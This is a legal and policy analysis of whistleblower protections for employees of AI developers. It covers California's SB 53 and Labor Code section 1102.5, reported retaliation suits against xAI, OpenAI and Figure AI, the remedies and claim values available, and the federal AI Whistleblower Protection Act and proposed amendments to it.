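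If her manager gave her a bad review on 15 March, inside the window, and the company relies on it to justify the dismissal, she can also challenge the review itself as retaliation. The presumption would then apply to the review. A colleague in Tokyo who reported and was dismissed on the same dates would have the presumption for the dismissal too.

### Devin Kim's case against xAI

Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024 and later led work on the tools its researchers used for post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training. He sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California state court on 9 June 2026. The lawsuit alleges that xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to company leaders on AI safety, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Neither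 company had commented when the suit was reported, so the public account comes only from Kim.

SB 53 took effect more than three months after Kim lost his job, so he has to rely on older California law. Section 1102.5 requires him to have reported what he reasonably believed was a breach of law. The complaint alleges that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. xAI can reply that the section protects information that "discloses a violation", and that a prediction of future violations doesn't disclose one.

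Kim's most specific allegation is that Ba tried to get round EU safety rules during the release of a model called Grok Code 1 by misrepresenting metrics to avoid a required audit, Financial Express reports. Section 1102.5 covers breaches of state and federal statutes and of local, state and federal rules, but not breaches of EU law alone, so Kim would need to show a reasonable belief that the same conduct also broke American law.

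In one respect, the older law, Section 1102.5, suits Kim's case better than SB 53 would have. It forbids an employer to punish someone because it believes he "may disclose" information. Kim never gave his presentation, but if it would have revealed a breach to people with authority over him, he can argue that xAI fired him to stop it. SB 53 bans retaliation "for disclosing" and doesn't mention disclosures that an employer fears.

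Kim's case looks stronger on the reason for his dismissal than on whether the law protected his warnings. By his account, Ba knew of his concerns, told him that "AI will kill us all anyway", and explained the firing only by saying they should go their separate ways. If that is accurate and xAI now says he performed badly, it will want supporting records from before mid-September 2025, which it may have.

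The complaint also alleges that Elon Musk, who founded xAI, wanted proper safety testing and that Ba defied him. This allegation helps Kim show that he was doing what the company had asked. It also lets xAI argue that it welcomed safety work and had no motive to punish it, although a company is generally responsible for a manager's decision to fire someone.

If Kim signed an arbitration clause, xAI could ask the judge to send the case to a private arbitrator. Another former xAI employee, who worked in finance, has filed an arbitration demand alleging unlawful activity at the company, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2025), which xAI was suing at the time.

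### Disputes over the employer's reason

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, an allegation she denies.

SB 53 was in force by then, but it might not have helped her. Harm to individual children through separate conversations would probably not meet the act's single-incident rule, so to be protected she would need to have reported a breach of law. If she did, her dismissal within weeks would fall inside the 90-day window.

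OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed her over the accusation of discrimination even if she had never objected to the launch. It wouldn't have to prove that she discriminated against anyone. The most useful evidence would be the date of the male employee's complaint, who investigated it, and whether the people who decided to dismiss her knew about her objections. If the complaint came before her objections and OpenAI had dismissed other executives over similar findings, it would have a good defence. She would have a good case if the investigation began only after she objected and others had kept their jobs after similar complaints.

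Robert Gruendel's suit against Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, involves two different explanations for his dismissal. CNBC reported in November 2025 that Gruendel, who was the company's head of product safety, had sued in federal court in California, alleging that Figure fired him that September, days after his most direct and best-documented safety complaints. He says he had warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. According to Gruendel, the company told him it was dismissing him because of a change in business direction. A spokesperson later told CNBC that Figure had dismissed him for poor performance, and called his allegations falsehoods that the company would discredit in court.

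A jury may take a changed explanation as a sign that neither version is true. But both can be true, because managers often give a gentle reason in person and a blunter one once they are being sued. Figure would be more convincing if it could produce written criticism of Gruendel's work from before he complained.

| Dispute | Time from warning to dismissal | Employer's stated reason | Evidence likely to matter most |
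|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and UBS | Less than two months, by his account | Financial | The good review just before, and how UBS chose whom to cut |
| Kim and xAI | Just before a planned presentation | None public by June 2026 | Performance records, and what the presentation contained |
| OpenAI executive | Weeks | Discrimination against a colleague | When the accusation arose, and how OpenAI treated others |
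| Gruendel and Figure AI | Days, by his account | Business direction, then performance | Which reason appears in earlier documents |

### What timing and documents can prove

All four of these workers can point to timing, but timing is stronger evidence in some jobs than in others. If a sales engineer makes a single report in five years, an unrelated dismissal in that period has about a 5 per cent chance of falling in the 90 days after the report (90 ÷ 1,826), so coincidence is a weak explanation for a dismissal in those 90 days. A safety researcher who files a written concern every month is always within 90 days of her last one, so the same timing gives a jury almost no evidence of retaliation.

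The researcher still benefits from California's presumption for reports of a breach, because section 1102.5 protects reports that are part of someone's job. To persuade a jury, though, she needs to show that something changed after a particular warning. For example, her ratings might have been good for two years and then fallen within a month of a report that delayed a launch.

A dated email is much better evidence than a conversation. UBS could deny that Murray had reported anything because he had raised the matter with his supervisor in person. An email also records what the worker believed at the time. It is easier to defend as a report of a breach if it says "This test breaks section 4 of our published framework" rather than "I'm not comfortable with this".

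Reporting anonymously makes retaliation harder to prove. A manager who doesn't know who sent a report can't have punished the sender for it, and the company will say he didn't know. If a researcher has used SB 53's anonymous channel and thinks her manager has guessed that she sent the report, she needs evidence that he did, such as a message from him naming her as the sender.

Comparisons with colleagues matter mainly at the second step. In Murray, the Supreme Court said the employer must show that it would have done the same to an otherwise identical employee who had not reported anything. In a layoff of 200 people, a worker's lawyer can check whether the company kept others with lower ratings. A safety team of six may have nobody comparable, which can hurt either side.

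### What a worker may keep

The documents that would best prove a whistleblower's case are often ones she isn't allowed to take home. An evaluation report may show that her warning was correct, but it may also contain the company's trade secrets. Section 1102.5 does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets or of the company's communications with its lawyers. A developer that finds confidential test results in a researcher's personal email could argue that it fired her for taking them, and it might well persuade a jury that it would have fired anyone who did the same.

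SB 53's own whistleblower section has no such exception. That helps a covered employee who gives technical details to the Attorney General, but it doesn't clearly entitle her to keep a private copy for a later lawsuit.

She can safely keep her offer letter, pay records, performance reviews addressed to her, and the dismissal letter. California also lets current and former employees request a copy of their personnel file, which the employer generally has to provide within 30 days. A private diary of dates, meetings and names is useful as long as she leaves out technical content.

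A dismissed employee must get the rest of her evidence through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. An email she sent to her manager from her work account is still on the company's servers after she loses access to it. If she notes the date and recipient, her lawyer can request it by description. The lawyer can also write to the company early to demand that it not delete anything. Discovery works less well for disappearing chat messages and in arbitration, where she usually gets fewer documents.

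### The employers' objections

PPG warned the California court that the contributing-factor test would send too many meritless claims to trial. Kruger answered that an employer can still win before trial if it has strong enough evidence that it would have acted anyway, and that a company unhappy with the test should ask the Legislature to change it. UBS and its supporters told the US Supreme Court that innocent employers would be liable for ordinary personnel decisions. The Court replied similarly and added that Congress had deliberately chosen a test that favors workers.

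This complaint is stronger coming from an AI developer than from a paint company, because objecting to launches is part of a safety researcher's job. A good researcher may object every few weeks, so almost any dismissal from the safety team will follow a recent warning. A researcher who expects to be dismissed for poor work could also file a report to protect herself, and the company would then need clear and convincing evidence to dismiss her.

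The employer's burden of proof is hardest to meet for young companies that keep few records. A start-up may have fired an engineer for good reasons that nobody wrote down, and a founder's honest recollection may not amount to clear and convincing evidence. The rule can therefore penalise poor record-keeping as well as retaliation. But the company can fix this with little effort by recording problems when they arise, and the worker has no way to create those records.

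Records that begin only after a report are much less persuasive than records that predate it. A developer that needs to dismiss someone who recently raised a concern would do better to give the decision to a manager who wasn't the subject of the report and doesn't know about it. PPG instead left Lawson's evaluations to the supervisor he had accused.

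## What a win pays, and whether it deters employers

A whistleblower wins if her employer can't show that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court, an arbitrator or an agency then decides what she is owed. Most of the available remedies are meant to restore what she lost, not to punish the company, and the one California wrote as a punishment is very small.

### What she can recover

A worker who wins under Sarbanes-Oxley is entitled to "all relief necessary to make the employee whole". Civic Source's *18 U.S.C. § 1514A* lists her old job with the same seniority, back pay with interest, and special damages that include her legal fees. Federal appeals courts have also allowed compensation for emotional distress. The act doesn't provide for punitive damages, which are meant to punish the employer, but some other federal laws do. Under the railroad safety law, for example, OSHA ordered Union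 Pacific in August 2025 to reinstate an engineer and pay over $300,000, including punitive damages (US Department of Labor, 2025).

Under section 1102.5, a worker can recover damages and a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, payable to her, not the state. A court may also award her legal fees if she wins, according to Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024). Legislators added the fee award in 2020. They did so despite warnings that it would encourage workers to sue instead of settling, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a guide by a law firm that represents employers.

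SB 53 is less complete, since the whistleblower section in AGORA's copy provides for legal fees and injunctions but doesn't mention back pay or damages. The Institute for Law & AI assumes that a worker who sues would be entitled to damages. A court would probably agree, because otherwise a researcher who had already found another job might recover only her legal fees.

| Remedy | Section 1102.5 | SB 53, danger report only | Sarbanes-Oxley |
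|---|---|---|---|
| Reinstatement | Yes | Yes, by injunction | Yes |
| Back pay | Yes | Probably, as damages | Yes, with interest |
| Lost equity | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled, but "make whole" helps |
| Damages for distress | Yes, in court | Probably | Yes |
| Punitive damages | Through a common-law claim | Through a common-law claim | No |
| Legal fees | The court may award them | The court may award them | Yes |
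| Civil penalty | Up to $10,000, paid to her | None of its own | None |

The common-law claim in the table is for dismissal that violates public policy, and a California worker can usually add it to her lawsuit. To get punitive damages, she needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and a senior manager must have committed or approved it. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation.

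California's Labor Commissioner can order reinstatement, lost wages with interest, and penalties under section 1102.5. An arbitration clause doesn't stop her. Her office's *2021 Retaliation Complaint Report* describes a 2021 appeals court ruling, *Crestwood Behavioral Health v. Lacy*, which held that she acts as a prosecutor when she investigates retaliation, so the Federal Arbitration Act doesn't apply. But SB 53's whistleblower section isn't in the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*, which lists the laws she enforces. A researcher who warned only of a danger, not a legal violation, may therefore have to sue or arbitrate.

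### Ten thousand dollars and a million

A large frontier developer that fails to report a critical safety incident or to follow its own safety framework can owe up to $1 million per violation. If it fires the employee who reported the failure, the civil penalty is at most $10,000.

The maximum retaliation penalty is 0.002 per cent of $500 million, the yearly revenue that makes a developer "large". A company with that revenue takes in the amount of the penalty about every ten minutes. The penalty is also less than a week's pay for an engineer earning $557,000 a year, the figure Anthropic staff report.

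The Institute for Law & AI criticises SB 53 for leaving the $10,000 penalty unchanged. A safety researcher may be even worse off than this criticism suggests, because the penalty applies to violations of "this section", meaning section 1102.5. If she reported a catastrophic danger but no breach of law, the company may owe no civil penalty.

Legislators cut the maximum penalty for reporting and framework breaches from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

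The larger penalty may apply to some retaliation. If a developer promises in its published framework not to punish staff who raise safety concerns, dismissing an employee for raising one arguably violates the framework. The Attorney General could then seek up to $1 million, but the employee would receive none of it, and a developer can avoid the risk by leaving the promise out.

The $10,000 penalty comes on top of whatever the worker recovers in damages and fees, so comparing the two penalties directly understates the cost of retaliation. Whether the law deters a developer depends on the total cost.

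### When half the pay is equity

Back pay covers what a worker would have earned, minus what she earned elsewhere or could reasonably have earned. Employers therefore owe less when the job market is busy and the worker is good at her job, because she can find work sooner. If a rival hires a dismissed AI researcher after a month on the same terms, her lost salary is only about $23,000.

Equity makes back pay harder to calculate. A court that counts only salary ignores the shares she would have earned, and one that includes them must choose a date to value them. If the company's value tripled between her dismissal and the judgment, shares worth $560,000 at dismissal would be worth $1.68 million at judgment, and an award based on the earlier date would give her a third of what she would have had. If the company's value fell, the earlier date would favor her.

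A dismissed employee can also lose vested equity. Many start-ups give departing staff 90 days to exercise their stock options, which means paying for the shares and often a tax bill. Someone who has just lost her salary may have to let the options lapse, and she would then have to persuade a court that the dismissal caused the loss.

An award can still be large when the whistleblower was highly paid. In a case that is far from typical, OSHA ordered Wells Fargo to pay a whistleblower $22 million, EHS Daily Advisor reported. The order was made under Sarbanes-Oxley, which does not allow punitive damages.

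### How often workers win or settle

OSHA publishes the outcomes of whistleblower complaints, which it calls determinations, broken down by statute. It recorded 803 determinations under Sarbanes-Oxley in fiscal years 2018 to 2023. In March 2026, OSHA's entry in the federal data catalogue still linked to the 2023 edition of these figures.

| Outcome at OSHA, Sarbanes-Oxley | Determinations | Share |
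|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the worker | 9 | 1% |
| Settled | 156 | 19% |
| Dismissed | 466 | 58% |
| Worker moved the case to court | 89 | 11% |
| Withdrawn | 83 | 10% |

Workers won 9 of the 475 cases that OSHA ruled on, or 1.9 per cent. The rate has hardly changed since the law was new. The Center for Public Integrity (2011) counted 21 findings for workers and 1,211 dismissals between 2002 and May 2011, a win rate of 1.7 per cent.

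These figures make a worker's prospects look worse than they are. An employer facing strong evidence has good reason to settle before OSHA rules, so the cases that remain are weaker on average. Some of the 89 workers who went to court may have won there, and others may have overturned a dismissal at a later hearing. If settlements count as successes, about one worker in five got something. OSHA's table doesn't show how much, and a settlement can be only a few weeks' pay.

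Workers win somewhat more often at later stages. Richard Moberly, a law professor, found that workers won 3.6 per cent of Sarbanes-Oxley cases at OSHA in the act's first three years and 6.5 per cent before administrative law judges. *Why Whistleblowers Lose* (Modesitt, 2013) lists the reasons Moberly identified for the losses: late filing, employers or reports that the act didn't cover, and too little evidence that the report contributed to the punishment. Modesitt had found no other empirical study of whistleblower claims, so reliable win rates for the courts are scarce.

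*Are whistleblowing laws working?* (Feinstein, Devine and colleagues, 2021) examined retaliation cases in 37 countries. In countries with at least 30 cases, slightly under 13 per cent of whistleblowers won a final decision, and the paper calls the compensation "meagre". Feinstein and Devine's organisation, the Government Accountability Project, represents whistleblowers. The United States had some of the best-drafted laws in the comparison, so good drafting evidently doesn't guarantee good results.

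The California Labor Commissioner's Office decided 237 retaliation complaints of all kinds in 2021 and found for the worker in nine. It awarded those nine an average of about $32,300 each, including $10,000 in penalties. Another 414 workers settled before a decision, for an average of just under $7,900. Many of these workers earned far less than an AI engineer, so the amounts are a poor guide to what an engineer would get. The odds are more relevant, and they suggest that a complaint to the Commissioner is mainly a way to start settlement talks.

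### Whether she gets her job back

Nine employers lost before California's Labor Commissioner in 2021, and her report does not show that any of them complied. One settled, two were negotiating, and the other six cases were waiting for her office to file in court. An employer that wilfully refuses to obey a reinstatement order can owe up to $100 a day, to a maximum of $20,000, according to the California Chamber of Commerce.

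Lizzet Aguilar and three colleagues lost their jobs at a Los Angeles McDonald's in September 2020 after complaining about its Covid precautions. A state hearing officer ruled in February 2023 that the restaurant's new owner should rehire them. By September 2023, Aguilar had been asked to re-apply and was still waiting for an orientation date (CalMatters, 2023).

OSHA's figures don't show how many reinstated workers stay. The best-known evidence comes from older cases about union organising. Paul Weiler, a Harvard law professor, reported in 1983 that only about 40 per cent of unlawfully dismissed workers entitled to reinstatement went back, and that nearly 80 per cent of those had left within a year or two. This suggests that fewer than one in ten of those entitled to reinstatement (0.4 × 0.2) were still there. AI engineers have more choice of employer than factory workers did, which probably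 makes them less likely to return.

A judge who thinks the relationship has broken down can instead award front pay, which covers future lost earnings. Front pay matters if a whistleblower can't find similar work. Modesitt cites a study of corporate fraud cases in which employees who spoke up often had to change industries and move. But if front pay excludes equity, it may, like back pay, leave out most of what an AI researcher would have earned.

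### What a claim is worth

Most successful claims end in a settlement, so the practical value of these remedies is what a company will pay to avoid a judgment. The figures below are invented, except that the pay is based on what Anthropic's engineers report:

- The researcher is out of work for a year and loses $280,000 in salary. She then finds a job with the same salary but no equity.
- She forfeits two years of unvested equity, worth $560,000, and its value doesn't change.
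- A court would add $50,000 for distress and the $10,000 penalty, for a total of $900,000.
- She has a 40 per cent chance of winning, and judgment takes three years.
- Her legal costs are $200,000, which the company pays if she wins.
- A dollar is worth 10 per cent less to her for each year she waits, even after interest.

If all payments fall at the end of the case, the claim is worth (0.4 × $900,000 − 0.6 × $200,000) ÷ 1.1³, or about $180,300, on the day she is dismissed. She should reject any offer below that if she can afford to wait.

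The company has a 40 per cent chance of paying her $900,000 plus $200,000 for her legal costs, and it will spend perhaps $400,000 on its own lawyers whatever happens. Discounted in the same way, its expected cost is about $631,000. Any settlement between $180,300 and $631,000 is therefore better for both sides than a trial. If she runs out of money first, the settlement will probably be near the bottom of that range.

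| What changes | Value of the claim to her |
|---|---|
| Nothing: court, three years | $180,300 |
| Judgment takes five years | $149,000 |
| No award of legal fees | $120,200 |
| The court ignores her equity | $12,000 |
| Double back pay, salary only | $264,500 |
| Double back pay, equity included | $432,800 |
| Arbitration: same odds and award | $272,700 |
| Arbitration: 30% chance, $600,000 award | $100,000 |

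Whether the court counts equity makes the largest difference. If it doesn't, she would need a better than 37 per cent chance of winning just to cover the risk of paying her own lawyer. Double back pay, which Dodd-Frank already provides for reports to the SEC, also helps much more if the court counts equity.

The two arbitration rows assume a decision within a year and legal costs of $100,000. If her odds and award stay the same, arbitration is better for her than court because it is faster and cheaper. With the full $900,000 at stake, it becomes worse than court once her chance of winning falls below about 30 per cent. The last row lowers both the odds and the award, in line with Colvin's finding that employees did worse on both in arbitration than at trial. If arbitration also halves the company's legal costs, its expected cost, which is also the most it would sensibly pay to settle, falls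 to about $373,000.

The $10,000 penalty adds only about $3,000 to the value of the whistleblower's claim, after allowing for her odds of winning and the delay. A $1 million penalty payable to her would add about $300,000.

The 40 per cent chance assumes a well-documented case. At the 13 per cent success rate that Feinstein and colleagues found, her expected legal costs would exceed her expected award. She would break even at about 18 per cent. Many lawyers for employees take a share of the award instead of charging by the hour, which removes that risk for her, but they have to make the same calculation before they accept her case.

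### Whether private suits do the deterring

The Institute for Law & AI accepts that the maximum penalty of $10,000 won't deter a large developer, but notes that a worker's own lawsuit might. The example gives this argument some support, because the case costs the company $631,000, or 63 times the maximum penalty, mostly for the award and legal fees. Legal fees can exceed the damages, as they did in Murray's case against UBS before an appeals court threw out the verdict.

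But $631,000 is less than half a day's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. An executive who thought only about money would hardly notice the cost of a retaliation claim if a safety report threatened to delay a major launch by a month. Punitive damages could change that, since nine times the $900,000 in the example is $8.1 million. But few workers can prove malice, and a company can't easily predict which ones will.

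Discovery may worry a developer more than damages do. To defend a dismissal in court, it may have to hand over the test results and internal messages behind the researcher's warning, and its executives may have to answer questions about them under oath. The Attorney General could later ask for the same material. A company with something to hide therefore has a strong reason not to retaliate, or to settle quickly if it does.

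Publicity may also deter employers. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA*, a guide for lawyers, warns developers of reputational damage and says agencies will probably treat retaliation as a serious obstruction of the law. AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, some of whom care a lot about safety, so a public case could hurt recruitment.

Arbitration weakens both of these pressures because it is private and involves less discovery. Settlements weaken them too, since they often require both sides to keep the terms confidential. The worker may be satisfied with the money, but her former colleagues don't learn that she was right or that the company paid. Moberly (2007) told Congress in *Testimony of Richard E. Moberly* that the public benefits from whistleblowing while the whistleblower bears most of the harm. A private settlement can compensate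 her without doing much to protect the next person who reports.

Legislators can also expose the people who order retaliation to criminal penalties. In California, violating section 1102.5 is already a misdemeanor. An individual can face up to a year in jail, but the maximum fine for a corporation is $5,000, and prosecutions are rare. Japan's amended law makes it a crime to dismiss or discipline someone for a protected report. An individual can face up to six months in prison, and a company can be fined up to ¥30 million, roughly $200,000. A large AI developer could easily pay that fine, but the risk of a criminal record might make a manager hesitate to sign a dismissal letter.

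## Writing a law that can be enforced

Anyone drafting a national law can learn from where a case under SB 53 is likely to fail. The main federal attempt so far is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792. Some of the ten-page bill's most important rules aren't in its text, because it borrows the Labor Department's procedure from an aviation safety law.

### Whom and what the bill would protect

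The U.S. Senate bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors of any business that pays them for work. It has no computing or revenue threshold and isn't limited to safety staff. A sales engineer, or a technician at a hospital that uses AI to read scans, would have the same protection as a safety researcher.

A worker could report any of three things:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology
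- a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI
- a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to national security or to the public's health or safety, if there has been a "failure to appropriately respond"

Under the bill, a whistleblower would need only a reasonable belief. She could tell a supervisor, a colleague with authority to act, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US Attorney General or any member of Congress. That would settle the doubt SB 53 leaves about briefing Congress, but the bill doesn't protect disclosures to the press.

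The danger standard has no minimum number of victims, so a near-certain injury to 40 people, too few for SB 53, could meet it. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used the standard for decades, and that courts haven't made people wait for a catastrophe before speaking up.

The words "failure to appropriately respond" narrow this protection. Gitau and colleagues call them unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and want Congress to delete them. A worker would have to show grounds for believing both that a danger exists and that the company handled it badly, and the company could claim that almost any response was appropriate.

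Timing is also a problem. The first person to notice a danger can't yet accuse the company of failing to respond to it. If a researcher tells her manager about a danger in the morning and he fires her in the afternoon, the company could argue that she hadn't reported any failure.

The bill also protects only people who have already provided information. Someone like Devin Kim, who says xAI fired him before he could present his concerns, would have an argument under section 1102.5 but not under the bill. The aviation law's own ban on retaliation covers a worker who "is about to provide" information, and Congress could copy those words.

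### Ninety days to complain

An AI worker would have to complain to the Labor Department before she could sue. The bill sets no deadline for this complaint, but it applies the "rules and procedures" of the aviation law, which gives workers 90 days. OSHA already uses that limit for complaints under the federal anti-money-laundering law, which uses the same procedure. Sarbanes-Oxley also uses that procedure but sets its own 180-day deadline.

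The bill's six-year limit applies only to the lawsuit, which a worker can bring only after complaining to the department, although Legal 500 describes the bill as giving whistleblowers six years to file. The limit is also awkwardly worded, barring an action more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after the worker learned the key facts. Taken literally, this bars a suit once either period has passed, but Gitau and colleagues read it as allowing a suit until the later of the two dates. The bill's absolute limit of ten years supports their reading, because it would have no effect if six years were always the maximum.

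Suppose a company dismisses a researcher on 10 March 2027. She has until 8 June to complain to the Labor Department. If she misses that deadline, she probably has no claim under the bill. If she files on 8 June and the department issues no final decision within 180 days, she can sue in federal court from 6 December until at least March 2030, and either side can ask for a jury.

One added sentence could give her 180 days. Congress could also let her go straight to court, as SB 53 does.

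### Pay, interim orders and contracts

A worker who wins would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her back pay with interest, and damages that include her legal costs. Either the Labor Department or a court could award all of this. Doubling helps least when she quickly finds other work. If a rival hires a researcher after a month, she has lost about $23,000 in salary and would receive about $46,000 in back pay.

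The bill doesn't mention interim relief, but the procedure it borrows probably provides for the same preliminary reinstatement order that OSHA issues under Sarbanes-Oxley. Gitau and colleagues take the view that the bill helps only people who have already won their case. The bill's text gives this some support, because it lists remedies for someone "prevailing", but that list doesn't clearly override the preliminary order.

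Such an order would have the same flaw as the one Exxon ignored for 635 days, because the dispute over that order was about the same aviation provision. Congress could fix this by letting workers ask a court to enforce "any preliminary or final order". It would also need to specify that the order stays in effect when a worker moves her case to federal court.

No contract could waive the bill's rights, including one that requires arbitration "prior to seeking relief". The Institute for Law & AI had recommended a ban on waivers modelled on the one in Sarbanes-Oxley. A clause that replaces court altogether also takes away the right to sue, so a company would have only a weak argument that "prior to" limits the ban to clauses that make arbitration a first step. Sarbanes-Oxley has a plainer rule that no clause requiring arbitration is valid for its claims, and copying it would avoid the dispute.

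The ban would not stop a company from starting arbitration against a former employee who criticises it in public, as Meta did against Sarah Wynn-Williams.

### How far the bill has got

Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, and the U.S. Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the House version, H.R. 3460, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025). *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, reports that twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill.

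Both of Grassley's attempts in 2026 would have bypassed that committee. The June proposal, Senate amendment 6115, would add the protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. The September request for unanimous consent had not produced a law by 5 November.

Unanimous consent is a poor route for anything contested. Shortly before the midterm elections, Senator Jon Husted sought it for a bill on data centres' energy costs, but Senate Democrats blocked the bill, which the House had passed by 417 votes to 3 (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*). Senator John Kennedy, who was planning to seek unanimous consent for a bill on AI "kill switches", said that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably also in the weeks after them (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety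 window is closing*).

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then expires. The defence bill is the most likely way for the whistleblower terms to pass before that date, but the Senate would have to adopt them as an amendment and the House would have to accept it. In November, the public bargaining over AI in that bill was about chip exports to China, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

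If the terms don't make it into the defence bill, their supporters must start again in a Congress where Democrats hold both chambers. Grassley will be in the minority, so a new bill will probably need a Democrat to lead it.

### Competing federal texts

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Sayidali and colleagues report that its whistleblower protections, like those in Grassley's bill and the defence amendment, use a reasonable-belief standard, protect reports made inside and outside the company, and bar pre-dispute arbitration clauses. They consider Grassley's bill the strongest of the three and praise the discussion draft least. They also credit the defence amendment with extending protection to contractors, but Grassley's bill already covered them.

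The draft's sponsors then divided it among House committees. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, its safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced on 23 July and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The act would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside reviews. A worker's right to sue could easily be left out when sponsors divide a bill this way, because a committee that oversees technology companies may leave employment claims to another committee.

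The FRONTIER Act and Grassley's whistleblower bill would work better together. A developer that hid an incident the FRONTIER Act required it to report would be breaking federal law, and Grassley's bill would protect an employee anywhere in the country who reported the breach. Without Grassley's bill, an employee in California could still rely on section 1102.5, which covers breaches of federal statutes, but colleagues in other states might have no comparable protection.

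As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties. Trahan's revision of 19 November would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The same outlet describes a Utah bill that would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. The bill died in the state senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed".

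Three other House members have released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies. If Congress passed both this bill and Grassley's, a researcher could probably report a danger to an on-site government evaluator and have legal protection for doing so.

### Closing the remaining gaps

Gitau and colleagues published their proposed amendments in July 2026 for the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a research group. In an August article, three of the four authors described the main gaps they saw in the bill. The bill doesn't address contracts that silence people before they report, leaves out testers whom the developer doesn't pay, and doesn't clearly protect equity.

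The bill wouldn't stop a company from keeping an unenforceable nondisclosure agreement in its hiring papers. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, which found that such agreements still discourage reports. They propose a version of SEC Rule 21F-17. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal 2024, and one of them led to an $18 million penalty.

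The rule works because the SEC can bring a case without waiting for a victim. Gitau and colleagues' draft clause doesn't name anyone to enforce it, and double back pay would give nothing to an employee who kept quiet and kept her job, because she lost no wages. They separately propose letting the Secretary of Labor fine companies, but only for breaches of the bill's subsection (a), the ban on retaliation. For the fines to cover the new clause, Congress would need to put it in that subsection or extend the fines to it.

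One proposal for outside testers would protect anyone who has access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. The ban on retaliation would bind any organisation that can influence that person's work under a written contract. There is precedent for protecting people who aren't direct employees: in Lawson v. FMR (2014), the US Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of a listed company's private contractors.

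The bill's remedies don't suit these people, however. If a developer cuts off an unpaid academic's access after she reports a dangerous result, an award of twice her back pay would give her nothing, and a court would need express power to restore her access. Researchers who test a public product without any special agreement would probably remain unprotected.

Gitau and colleagues would add equity by name to the double back pay, while Sayidali and colleagues would expressly define a clawback of equity as retaliation. A good law needs both, because the first helps someone whose dismissal stopped her shares from vesting, and the second helps someone who has already left and whose former employer threatens the shares she holds. The bill already forbids discrimination in "post-employment" terms, which gives a former employee an argument against a clawback. But OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024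 threatened people for refusing to sign, before they had reported anything. A ban on retaliation for reports wouldn't have covered that threat, so the rule against silencing contracts has to.

The July proposals also include simpler changes. The law would cover reports of breaches of state AI laws as well as federal ones. It would also protect people who help a colleague report or who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal. A punishment within 90 days of a report would count as retaliation unless the company proved otherwise. California's version leaves unclear how much evidence a company needs to rebut that presumption, so Congress should require clear and convincing evidence.

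The proposed penalties are much harsher than anything in SB 53. A company could owe up to 1 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation. At $5 billion in revenue, that is $50 million, or 5,000 times the maximum under section 1102.5. Managers could also go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years in "aggravated" cases, which would include retaliation against anyone who had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. Those disclosures are the main reason for the bill, so the heavier sentence would apply to many typical cases, and some legislators who support the rest of the bill may object.

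### Secrets, security and bad faith

The Institute for Law & AI takes developers' worry about trade secrets seriously, because if a law protected every disclosure, a company could get a competitor's model weights by hiring one of that competitor's engineers. Grassley's bill avoids this because it doesn't protect reports made to competitors.

The bill may protect secrets too strongly, because it leaves the same gap as SB 53 for warnings about lawful dangers. It covers only a "lawful act", and although it calls a failure to respond to a danger an "AI violation", it doesn't make that failure illegal. A researcher who attached a secret test method to her warning might therefore fall outside both the Defend Trade Secrets Act and the bill. The EU directive addresses this by treating the disclosure of a trade secret as lawful when the report meets the directive's conditions. Congress could do the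 same for confidential reports to the government.

The security objection is stronger, because a report that explains how a model helps someone make a pathogen is dangerous in the wrong hands. Under the bill, a whistleblower could send it to any member of Congress, and possibly to a small-town police department, since that is a law enforcement agency. The bill doesn't create a hotline or designated office that can handle such material securely. The Institute for Law & AI recommends one, and suggests the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

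The institute adds that, if companies remain worried, a law could protect only reports to that office. This would keep secrets safer, but workers would depend entirely on one office having the staff and the will to act. It seems better to make the office the normal recipient of technical details and to keep protecting less detailed warnings to Congress.

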